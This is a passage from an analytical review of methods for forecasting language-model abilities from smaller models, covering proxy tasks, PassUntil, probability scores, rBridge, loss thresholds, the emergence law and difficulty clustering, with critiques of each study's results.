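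The order of the recipes changes with model size. On T-Eval, the best recipe at 1.8 billion parameters came third at 7 billion. Ranking the larger models by the small models' true T-Eval scores, rather than forecasts, would still put 4 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Magnusson and colleagues also often saw one data recipe overtake another as models grew. To rank recipes for a 7-billion-parameter model with this method, a developer therefore has to start training models of that size.

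The small models may also be a poor guide because they can hardly use tools. *ToLeaP* reports an average of about 65 over the six parts of T-Eval for the slightly smaller Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct when it answers in plain text, while the 1.8-billion-parameter models here average 22 to 24. The scoring may differ between the two studies, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The 7-billion-parameter models score 56 to 60, so their ranking better reflects differences in the ability to use tools.

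Neither paper forecasts a T-Eval score, and judging by the published numbers, the weighted sum would probably predict it poorly. The three models trained on 500 billion tokens average 45.3 on the proxies and 16.6 on T-Eval. The six fully trained models of the same size average 47.2 and 22.7, a rise of 3.2 T-Eval points for each proxy point. The 7-billion-parameter models average 51.7 on the proxies, so a straight line through the smaller models' averages would put them at 37 on T-Eval, but they scored 58.

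A curve could fit all three groups, because higher proxy averages go with higher T-Eval averages. But the 1.8-billion-parameter results alone could not have shown where the curve steepens, or whether it does. The tests also cover only two model sizes, so they can't locate the size at which T-Eval scores start to climb faster. If there is such a size for these recipes, it lies between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters.

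## Finer scores on the target task itself

The six proxy tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to forecast tool use test other skills, such as reading comprehension and idioms. A developer can instead measure the target task itself more finely. A half-trained model may get every question wrong and still come closer to the right answers as training goes on, and a score that captures this progress could replace a proxy task. The developer then doesn't have to show that two different skills are correlated across models. The finer score still has to rank models in the same order as the score the developer cares about, and often it does not.

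### Counting attempts until one succeeds

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can give a different answer to the same question every time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used this to measure very small success rates. Their method, PassUntil, draws answers to a question until *r* of them are correct, then divides by the number of draws *K*:

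PU = r / K

If the first correct answer comes on the 2,000th try, the score is 0.05%. On an ordinary test, which allows one try, the model would almost always score zero. Hu and colleagues stopped sampling after one or two correct answers, depending on the setting, or after 100,000 tries (10,000 on HumanEval).

Stopping at the first success overstates small success rates. If the true rate is *p* and the first success comes on try *K*, the average value of 1/*K* is −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. Lower rates are overstated by a larger factor, so weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. Hu and colleagues may have avoided this for two HumanEval questions, where the rates they report are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests a fixed 1,600 tries per question.

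They derived the growth of PU with model size from the scaling law for loss. Suppose the loss on each token of a correct answer falls toward zero as *N*^−α, where *N* is the number of parameters. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, so

PU = exp(−c N^−α)

and ln(−ln PU) plotted against ln *N* is a straight line. The next table uses invented numbers, with α = 0.3, to show what such a line looks like on a test of 164 questions, the size of HumanEval.

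| Parameters | Success rate per try | Expected correct answers, one try each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 1% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 10% | 16 |
| 100 billion | 32% | 52 |
| 1,000 billion | 56% | 92 |

With one try per question, the two smallest models score about zero and the ability seems to appear at 10 billion parameters. PassUntil gives the two smallest models different scores, and extending a line through those scores would forecast the scores of the other three.

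Hu and colleagues tested the law on two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one trained on code and the other on code and text. They fitted it to the six smaller models in each series and forecast the performance of the largest, using either a single line for the average score or a separate line for each question. The second method used the model's loss on the reference answer where successes were too rare to fit.

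| Test | Training data | Measured | Forecast from the average | Forecast per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues highlight the first row, where the per-question forecast was off by 0.05% of the measured value, the best of the four results. On Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a sequence of emojis describes, the per-question forecast was 19% too high and less accurate than the simpler one. The forecasts also extrapolate only a short way, since the largest model is 1.6 times the size of the next largest, or about 2.5 times the compute.

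Some abilities do not follow the line. In eight BIG-Bench tasks, the model must copy an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting a date with exclamation marks between its parts. On five of them, success grew increasingly fast with model size, so a line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the success of larger ones. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries.

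They suggest this happens because a model may have several internal ways to solve a task. If each improves along its own line and the best one determines the result, performance improves faster whenever a steeper line takes over. They also prove that multi-step reasoning would have the opposite effect, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the overall result. The explanation fits the curves, but they did not look inside the models for such mechanisms.

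If a model succeeded only once in 100,000 tries on each case, measuring tool use this way on T-Eval's 23,305 cases would take more than two billion answers.

### Probability on the wrong options

PassUntil is no use on multiple-choice tests, because even a model that guesses among four options succeeds by the fourth try on average. The obvious substitute is the probability the model gives to the correct option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why this probability can rise smoothly while accuracy does not.

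A program grades each question by converting the model's probabilities for the options into shares that add up to 1. It marks the answer right if the correct option has the largest share. In this invented example, the probability of the correct option triples each time the model grows.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Share of correct option | Graded |
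|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | Right |
| Medium | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 35% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 67% | Right |

The medium model has learned more about the topic, but a tempting wrong answer has gained even more probability than the right one. A forecaster could not have predicted the grades from the first column alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks by computing, for each question, the correlation between a model's score and its training compute. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the loss on the correct option, but only 40% did when it was the correct option's share of the probability. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. This is consistent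 with Du and colleagues' finding that the jump on MMLU remained under smooth metrics.

They argue that shifts among wrong options do not average out over a benchmark, because a shift matters only if it pushes a wrong option past the right one. That is plausible, but their statistics describe single questions. They did not forecast the accuracy of whole benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains after averaging over thousands of questions.

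### Probabilities as a guide to data

A score that forecasts accuracy poorly can still rank training recipes well. Magnusson and colleagues tried several probability scores on their 25 data recipes, using small models to predict which recipe would give the better accuracy at 1 billion parameters. At small sizes, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, each did at least as well as accuracy on most tasks.

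It is surprising that the second score works, because it ignores which option is correct and so rewards a model for assigning high probability to wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text on the topic the model was trained on. Topic coverage is one of the main differences between data recipes, so the score can help someone choose between them.

The gain was largest on code. Small models almost never write a working program, so their accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP ranked the recipes no better than chance. The probability they assigned to the reference program ranked about 80% of recipe pairs correctly. As models came within a factor of ten of the target's compute, accuracy became the better predictor, and the probability scores sometimes got worse.

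On two math benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near chance even with probability scores. It rose above 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also used probability instead of accuracy as the target at 1 billion parameters. The reference solutions may be poor text for this purpose, or 1-billion-parameter models may be so bad at math that their accuracy ranking is mostly noise. Changing the target raises decision accuracy, but it doesn't show developers which recipe will produce the most correct answers.

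Training these models took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. Magnusson and colleagues released all the models, so other researchers have been able to test new scores on the same 25 recipes without repeating the training.

### rBridge: a frontier model's reasoning as the reference text

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve the reference text used to compute a model's loss. The accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, tended to fall during training, while larger models trained on the same data improved steadily. The small model's loss on the benchmark's own solutions fell smoothly, but on benchmarks whose answers look less like ordinary text, the loss was noisy too.

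Their score, called rBridge, takes four steps:

1. A frontier model (GPT-4o in their main tests) solves each question and writes out its reasoning. The researchers keep the reasoning and the probability the model gave to each token, and discard the final answer.
2. The small model reads the question and the reasoning. It generates nothing. The researchers record its loss on each token.
3. Each token gets a weight equal to the frontier model's probability for it. The two models may split text into tokens differently, so the researchers give each letter the probability of the token it came from, then average over the letters in each of the small model's tokens. They rescale the weights so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
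4. They multiply each loss by its weight and average the products.

Here is the calculation for four tokens, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Frontier model's probability | Weight | Small model's probability | Loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| sum | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.54 |
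| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The weighted losses average 0.89, compared with 1.85 for the plain losses. "Therefore" drops out of the weighted average because the frontier model could easily have started the sentence another way. Koh and colleagues hope the weights pick out the tokens that matter for solving the problem. But a frontier model is also confident about trivial tokens, such as "the" here, and is often least confident where the solution could continue in several ways.

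### What rBridge can forecast

Koh and colleagues first ranked Magnusson and colleagues' 25 data recipes, using models of 3.7 to 98 million parameters to predict results at 1.2 billion on two multiple-choice tests, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. rBridge ordered 80.8% of pairs correctly and matched the decision accuracy of other scores with 100 to 733 times less compute. Koh and colleagues left out MATH500 and MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) because results at 1.2 billion parameters are too noisy, so this experiment does not cover the reasoning abilities that rBridge is meant for.

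For those, they used larger models, with 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data mixture and saved every 250 billion tokens up to 3.75 trillion. They paired the small model's score at each checkpoint with the large model's accuracy after the same number of tokens, and fitted a curve to the pairs. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the table gives the share of variance that the curve explained when the small model's score was its accuracy, its loss on the benchmark's answers, its loss on the frontier model's reasoning, or rBridge.

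| Benchmark | Accuracy | Loss on benchmark's answers | Loss on reasoning | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

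Nearly all of the improvement comes from the reasoning text, and the weights raise the average by less than 0.01. The text helps most on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, whose answers are only a few words long. It does not help on HumanEval, whose answers are complete programs. Magnusson and colleagues' simpler probability score also worked well on that benchmark. The pattern was the same at 32 billion parameters, and rBridge's average error on held-out checkpoints was about 1.5 points at both sizes.

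These results often support a weaker claim than "a 1B model forecasts a 32B one." Fitting the curve requires the large model's accuracy at most of the 15 checkpoints, so the developer has already trained the large model. A held-out checkpoint usually lies between two that were used in the fit. Both models also improve with training, so any quantity that changes steadily during training, such as the number of tokens, would fit fairly well. Koh and colleagues compared rBridge with six other scores, but not with the token count.

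In a third test, which is closer to a real forecast, Koh and colleagues fitted the curve on one dataset with 1- and 7-billion-parameter models. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a second dataset for a trillion tokens and used the curve to forecast the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that data.

| Benchmark | First dataset, measured | Second dataset, measured | Second dataset, forecast |
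|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| MATH500 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 56.9 | 51.5 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10.2 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4 | 44.6 | 54.3 |

Four of the five forecasts are within 1.5 points, and all five put the two datasets in the right order. Unlike the proxy-task method, this method forecasts a score as well as a ranking, and each further dataset would need only a small model. But the test covers only one pair of datasets, and the CommonsenseQA forecast is off by almost 10 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, both measured scores are close to chance. MMLU-Pro is also the only benchmark where the plain loss on the reasoning text got the order wrong, so the weighted loss does better on ordering only in a comparison between two models that score near chance.

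Koh and colleagues argue that proxy tasks are a poorer choice than finer scores on the target task, because a different benchmark adds noise. In their test, 98-million-parameter models ranked the data recipes less accurately, on average, when they were scored on a benchmark other than the target. That average covers benchmarks nobody had selected for relevance, so it does not show that a selected and weighted set, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, would also be less accurate.

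### Eighty statistics from one reading

Patel and colleagues also have a model read an expert's solution, but they record more than the loss, computing ten statistics from the model's probabilities at each token. In the example column, the expert wrote "12", and the model gave a probability of 0.5 to "7", 0.3 to "12" and 0.1 to each of two other tokens.

| Statistic | What it measures | Example |
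|---|---|---|
| Loss | Negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's token | 1.20 |
| Top-*k* accuracy (*k* = 1, 2, 3, 5) | Whether the expert's token is among the model's *k* likeliest | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Rank | Position of the expert's token in the model's order | 2 |
| Reciprocal rank | One divided by the rank | 0.5 |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability (0 to 1) | 0.10 |
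| Margin | Highest probability minus that of the expert's token | 0.2 |
| Wrong confidence | Highest probability, if the model's first choice is wrong | 0.5 |

They average each statistic over the last 1,000 tokens of a solution in eight ways. One weights all tokens equally, and others give more weight to rare tokens, common tokens or places where the model's predictions are uncertain. Ten statistics with eight weightings make 80 measures, all computed in one pass through the text.

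A weighted sum of these measures ranked 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81 on held-out benchmarks, against 0.36 for loss on general web text. However, Patel and colleagues fitted the weights to the scores of a random 60% of the models, about 11 of them, on four other benchmarks, then computed the correlation over all 18. With 80 weights and so few models, the weighted sum may partly reflect which models are good in general. Patel and colleagues could have tested this by ranking the models by average score on the four known benchmarks, but they do not report such a ranking. Their method has a clearer advantage for a new model that nobody has run on any hard benchmark.

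The amount of training data also matters. With three benchmarks held out and half of the models used, the correlation was still 0.74. When training on a single benchmark, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on the number of models.

Patel and colleagues also ranked the 25 data recipes, this time against the average of ten benchmarks at 1 billion parameters. Their best single measure ordered more than 85% of pairs of recipes correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by the small models' accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target's compute to do as well, hence the figure of 10,000 times less compute. The measure also beat rBridge at almost every budget. But they picked it from 80 measures after seeing the results, so the 85% is probably somewhat too high.

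### Extrapolating over an 18-fold range of compute

The third test follows one model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, through training. Patel and colleagues first checked that their measures change smoothly across its checkpoints. They then fitted the curve *a* − *b t*^−*c*, where *t* is the training step, up to step 350,000 and extended it to step 1.3 million. Across six reasoning benchmarks, the curve's error averaged 3% of the measure's range over training.

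They then used the measures to predict accuracy on ten easier multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted a curve from the measure to accuracy, using checkpoints up to step 80,000, and tested it at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based only on the number of steps. The measures had the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks.

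Patel and colleagues seem to have put the final checkpoint's own measured value into the curve. If so, the result shows that the link between measure and accuracy holds over an 18-fold range, but a developer at step 80,000 would have to extrapolate that value as well. The curve based on steps is a real forecast because the final step number is known in advance, so the comparison favors the other two curves. Patel and colleagues tested the two stages of a full forecast only separately.

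None of the ten benchmarks is a clear case of an emergent ability either. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown this kind of extrapolation on hard reasoning benchmarks, and that all their checkpoints come from one model family.

### One proxy in two settings

rBridge ranked data recipes well and then failed when Patel and colleagues applied it to their 18 reasoning models. Its average correlation with the benchmark scores was 0.33, slightly below the 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. They ran their own version of it, and in the data-selection test used Llama 3.3 70B in place of GPT-4o, but the difference in setting is a likelier cause than the choice of expert.

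The models trained on the 25 data recipes share an architecture, a tokenizer and a training procedure, so a lower loss on the same text usually means a better model. The 18 reasoning models come from six families, so their losses are harder to compare. A model with a larger vocabulary splits the same solution into fewer tokens and tends to have a higher loss on each, regardless of how well it reasons. Further training also gives each family its own way of writing solutions, and a strong model can assign a low probability to a solution written in another model's style.

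The best of Patel and colleagues' measures also depends on the setting. For ranking data recipes, it was top-5 accuracy with extra weight on common tokens. For ranking the 18 reasoning models, it was top-1 accuracy with extra weight on rare tokens, and the best combination of three measures gave the data-recipe measure a negative weight. This makes sense, because models of a few million parameters are still learning common words, while all 18 reasoning models know them and differ on technical terms and key numbers. A measure chosen for ranking data recipes can therefore mislead a developer who uses it to rank reasoning models.

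Like Patel and colleagues, Koh and colleagues did not test tool use or agent tasks. A score for a tool-use transcript would have to exclude the text that the tools returned, because a model can use a weather service without predicting the weather.

### Expert solutions and abilities that no model has

Expert solutions cost little if a model can write them. Koh and colleagues paid less than $10 per benchmark. Patel and colleagues needed under five minutes to compute their measures for one evaluation, whereas generating a model's own answers to 100 hard problems took about two hours. rBridge requires the expert's token probabilities, which the makers of closed models may not provide. The measures from Patel and colleagues require only the text of the solution, so a person could write it.

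Nobody has tested that yet. All the experts in both papers were language models. Human solutions would take far longer to produce. At an hour each, the 448 science questions of GPQA would take 448 hours. Human solutions would also read differently from a model's step-by-step reasoning, and Koh and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the text matters a great deal.

Correctness seems to matter less. Both groups kept solutions that reached the wrong answer, and Koh and colleagues found that removing them barely helped. This is unsurprising if few solutions were wrong, but if many were, much of what these scores measure is familiarity with how solutions to such problems look.

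Human solutions could, in principle, let researchers forecast abilities that no model has yet, which the correlation method for choosing proxy tasks cannot do. A person can write a proof or an experimental plan that no model could produce, and researchers can measure how well each model follows it. Patel and colleagues suggest this for fields such as drug discovery. For dangerous abilities, however, the solutions would themselves be hazardous to write and store.

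Even then, the text alone does not give a forecast. Forecasters have to choose which of the 80 measures to trust, and without scores on the target task, they must base that choice on other tasks. Patel and colleagues' results on held-out benchmarks suggest that a choice made on some hard reasoning tests carries over to others, but their models could already solve some of the problems in every test. Converting a measure into an expected score also requires at least a few models that sometimes succeed on the target task. Drawing thousands of answers per question, as Hu and colleagues did, could find those models earlier, when they succeed once in 10,000 tries and still score zero on an ordinary test.

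## Forecasting the scale at which an ability appears

The tool-use tests ranked recipes at one model size, so they can't show how large or how well trained a model must be before an ability appears. To forecast that, researchers need a measure of scale they can predict and the value at which the ability appears. Most use pretraining loss as the measure.

### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues write their loss threshold of about 2.2 into a formula, in which η is the threshold and guessing counts as zero:

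score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here *f* is a function that rises as the loss *L* falls. Combining this with the power law for loss, L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α, gives the number of parameters in the smallest model with the ability:

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The exponent α is small, so a small error in the loss threshold becomes a large error in the predicted model size. Meta's four LLaMA 2 models, all trained on 2 trillion tokens, illustrate how large. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) read the models' losses from Meta's chart as 1.75, 1.675, 1.575 and 1.5 at 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. A power law with α = 0.067 and L∞ = 0 fits all four values to within 0.005. Extending it gives the size at which a model would reach each threshold.

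| Loss threshold | Smallest model with the ability |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 27 billion parameters |
| 1.5 | 70 billion |
| 1.4 | 200 billion |
| 1.3 | 600 billion |

Each step of 0.1 multiplies the required size by nearly three, and a value of L∞ above zero would make the steps larger still.

A threshold also applies only to models that share their training data. Du and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first version, from March 2024, that models with the same loss perform the same on a range of tasks. Their NeurIPS version adds the condition that the corpus, tokenizer and architecture stay fixed. Their own models had always met this condition, so the new wording limits the claim to what they had mostly tested.

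Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* that if a developer changes the mixture of training data so that the loss on code rises while the loss on general text falls, the average loss may stay the same, but the two models will have different abilities. Snell and colleagues observed such a difference between two families of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, which trained on different corpora. They measured the loss of both families on the same held-out web text and found that MMLU scores began to rise at a loss of 2.23 in V1 and 2.32 in V2.

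OpenLLaMA V1 began to improve on MMLU at a loss of about 1.81 on its own training data, far below the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found. It began to improve on GSM8K earlier, at 1.98, whereas Du and colleagues found one threshold for both tasks. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how they define the start of a rise, since the first gains on GSM8K left the score under 3%. Even so, a loss threshold found in one model family does not reliably predict when another family will begin to improve.

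Holding the training data fixed may not make loss a reliable predictor of performance either. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models could beat larger ones with the same loss on the CEval benchmark (probably the Chinese exam). On GSM8K, models trained with a cosine learning-rate schedule did worse than models with the same loss trained at a constant rate. The schedule is one of the two things that Zhang and colleagues varied between recipes, so loss alone could have misled them even on identical data.

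### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues try to estimate a threshold by fine-tuning only models that have not reached it. A model that scores at chance with a few worked examples in its prompt may score well above chance after fine-tuning on a few hundred. Fine-tuning therefore lets the ability emerge in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data lets it emerge in still weaker ones.

They describe the score of a model with pretraining loss *L* as a flat line that turns upward at a loss of *E*:

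score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

*B* is the score at chance and *A* is the slope after the turn. The emergence law describes how *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

The constants *k*, α (unrelated to the α in the loss formula) and *C* come from fitting all the fine-tuned models' scores at once. To forecast emergence without fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues set *D* to the number of worked examples in the prompt. They can't set it to zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but any value from one to about ten times the number in the prompt gave similar forecasts. The next table uses the invented constants *k* = 0.03, α = 1.5 and *C* = 1.8.

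| Examples of the task | Loss at which the ability appears | Visible in a model with a loss of 2.0? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, by fine-tuning | 2.34 | Yes |
| 250, by fine-tuning | 2.19 | Yes |
| 100, by fine-tuning | 2.10 | Yes |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.86 | No |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can measure the first three rows and extrapolate to the fourth.

Snell and colleagues tested the law on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA V1 with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted it to six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on several amounts of data, and used the larger models to find where the ability actually appeared. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). MMLU has no training set, so they fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its validation questions.

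In the table, the interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. The lead is the compute of the first model to show the ability, divided by the compute of the best model in the earliest successful forecast.

| Task | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Error | 90% interval | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9× |
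| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3× |

Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it is within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. All four forecasts meet this threshold easily. But in the LLaMA 2 figures above, a difference of 0.1 nats separates the models with 13 and 34 billion parameters, a factor of 2.6 in size. A forecast could therefore count as successful and still be wrong about the scale by a larger factor than the lead it gives on CommonsenseQA or CoLA. The actual errors are smaller, and an error of 0.04 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in parameters.

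The 90% intervals are too narrow. The measured values for MMLU and CoLA both fall outside them, which would happen about one time in twenty if the intervals were accurate and the tasks independent. Intervals estimated by refitting the law to resampled data also exclude both values.

Snell and colleagues tested how far ahead the method works by leaving out the latest checkpoints one by one and refitting the law. The table gives the error in nats.

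| Latest checkpoints left out | MMLU | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.110 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 4 | 2.308 | 0.044 | 0.581 | 1.039 |

When the method fails, its errors are usually large. An error of 2 nats is larger than the losses being predicted. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out a single checkpoint raises the error from 0.003 to 0.985, and the uncertainty estimate does not reveal the failure, because 90% of its likely values are wrong by 0.86 or more. The lead of 1.9 on that task is the distance from the best 3-billion-parameter checkpoint to the first larger model that could do the task.

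GSM8K is the most stable of the four, but its lead of 3.9 counts a success that comes after a narrow failure. The full fit also includes three small checkpoints that were already past the measured emergence threshold, though they scored under 3%. Without them, the error is 0.110, just over the limit.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects the forecast. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples at each amount of data. On CommonsenseQA, a fit to the first sample alone missed by 1.557 nats and a fit to the second by 0.035. Across all four tasks, 26 of the 72 refits with less data or fewer checkpoints missed by more than 0.1. A developer can run the same refits before the ability appears, and should distrust a forecast that changes a lot when a checkpoint or a sample is left out.

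Snell and colleagues also used the law to rank two training corpora using only small models, correctly forecasting that OpenLLaMA V2 would reach MMLU's point of emergence at a higher loss than V1. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, of which the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. They forecast that a LLaMA 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to start solving them, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion by the resampling method. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so the forecast remains untested.

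The fine-tuning method comes closer than the proxy-task method to forecasting an ability that no available model has, because it doesn't need a successful model for comparison. It does need training examples of the task, and fine-tuning has to improve performance on it. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning helps less with agents, which combine many skills. To forecast a dangerous ability, the forecaster would have to train a model to have it, which would create some of the risk being forecast.

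The method might suit tool use, since sets of example function calls exist and brief fine-tuning already produces measurable T-Eval scores. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same dataset, so their results give only one value of *D*. Repeating the fine-tuning on smaller samples would take little compute and could show the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

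### Extrapolating scores above the threshold

Forecasts can span a much larger gap in compute once small models have some of the ability. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, on tasks where the small models already did better than chance.

Chen and colleagues forecast scores by predicting a model's loss from its compute, then its score from its loss. They trained 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters, fitted a power law to the final losses, and fitted a straight line from loss to score using checkpoints saved during training. The forecasts for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which used about 5 and 10 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, were within 5% and 10% of the measured scores.

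These are relative errors, so 5% of a score of 60 is 3 points. The straight line uses only checkpoints that beat guessing by at least 5 points, because scores at chance would flatten it. The method can therefore predict how good a model will become at a task, but not when it will first be able to do it.

Xu and colleagues think it is wrong to fit one curve to a whole benchmark, because models learn its questions at very different scales. Their method, Clustering-On-Difficulty, groups similar questions and forecasts each group separately. They trained nine models on the same data mixture, from 122 million to 70 billion parameters, and used the eight smaller ones to forecast the largest.

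1. Each small model answers every question 100 times, and the researchers record the share of correct answers. To reduce noise, they also average over the checkpoints just before and after.
2. They group questions whose pass rates change with model size in a similar way, with at least ten questions in each group.
3. They fit a curve to each group and keep only the groups that improve steadily.
4. They extend those curves to the large model's compute and average the results, which gives a forecast for the predictable part of the benchmark.
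5. They convert that forecast into a score on the whole benchmark, using a smooth curve that relates the two in existing models.

The next table shows, with invented pass rates, how three questions would fare.

| Question | 0.1 billion parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion | 12 billion | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 20% | 55% | 62% | Its group is extrapolated |
| Q | 40% | 38% | 41% | 39% | Its group is dropped, because it does not improve |
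| R | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Removed before the grouping |

The curve for each group is

y(C) = g + (1 − g) exp(−a C^(−b) − c)

where *C* is compute, *g* is the score from guessing, *a* and *b* set how quickly scores rise, and *c* sets a ceiling. With *g* = 0 and *c* = 0.1, for example, no amount of compute takes the score above 90%. The formula assumes that the questions in a group are about equally hard. If a model passes one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the true average is 50%, but a calculation from the average loss gives only 30%.

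The largest model used about 27 times as much compute as the biggest model in the fit. The errors below are in percentage points and cover eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The last row comes from Xu and colleagues' published scores for Qwen2-72B, an existing open model of about the same size.

| Method | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss to score, as in Chen and colleagues | 5.29 | 9.39 |
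| Power law in several segments | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| One curve for pass rates | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| One exponential curve per benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Clustering-On-Difficulty without Qwen2-72B | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| Clustering-On-Difficulty with Qwen2-72B | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| Assuming the same scores as Qwen2-72B | 2.62 | 5.96 |

The headline error of 1.55 depends on Qwen2-72B, which Xu and colleagues use in step 5 to determine the conversion curve. That is reasonable for a company training a model that others have already matched. But anyone forecasting a model better than all existing ones has no such reference, so the error of 2.65 is more relevant. That error is still lower than those of the four simpler methods, but no lower than the error from assuming that the new model will score the same as Qwen2-72B.

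Hindsight may also have helped, because Xu and colleagues compared different ways of grouping the questions on the same target model. The other groupings had mean errors between 2.5 and 3.4 points, even with Qwen2-72B. In a test on a model with a different architecture, which activates 32 billion parameters at a time, the mean error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11.

Question R is the one that matters for emergence. Xu and colleagues remove questions like R, which no small model solves, because they can't estimate when such questions will become solvable. Step 5 accounts for them indirectly by assuming that performance on hard questions improves along with the rest of the benchmark. This works when a benchmark has only a few such questions and small models solve some of the others. If every question were like R, there would be no groups to extrapolate.

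### Tasks that do not improve smoothly

The eight benchmarks in that test are large and well known, and scores on them mostly rise with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against loss for a broader set of 46 tasks. The tasks came from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained models of many sizes on several corpora. Scores on 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit. The other 28 fell into five patterns.

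| Pattern | How scores change as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | They get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | They change direction, for example falling and then rising |
| Noisy | They improve, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | They show no clear relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | They stay flat, then climb steeply and level off |

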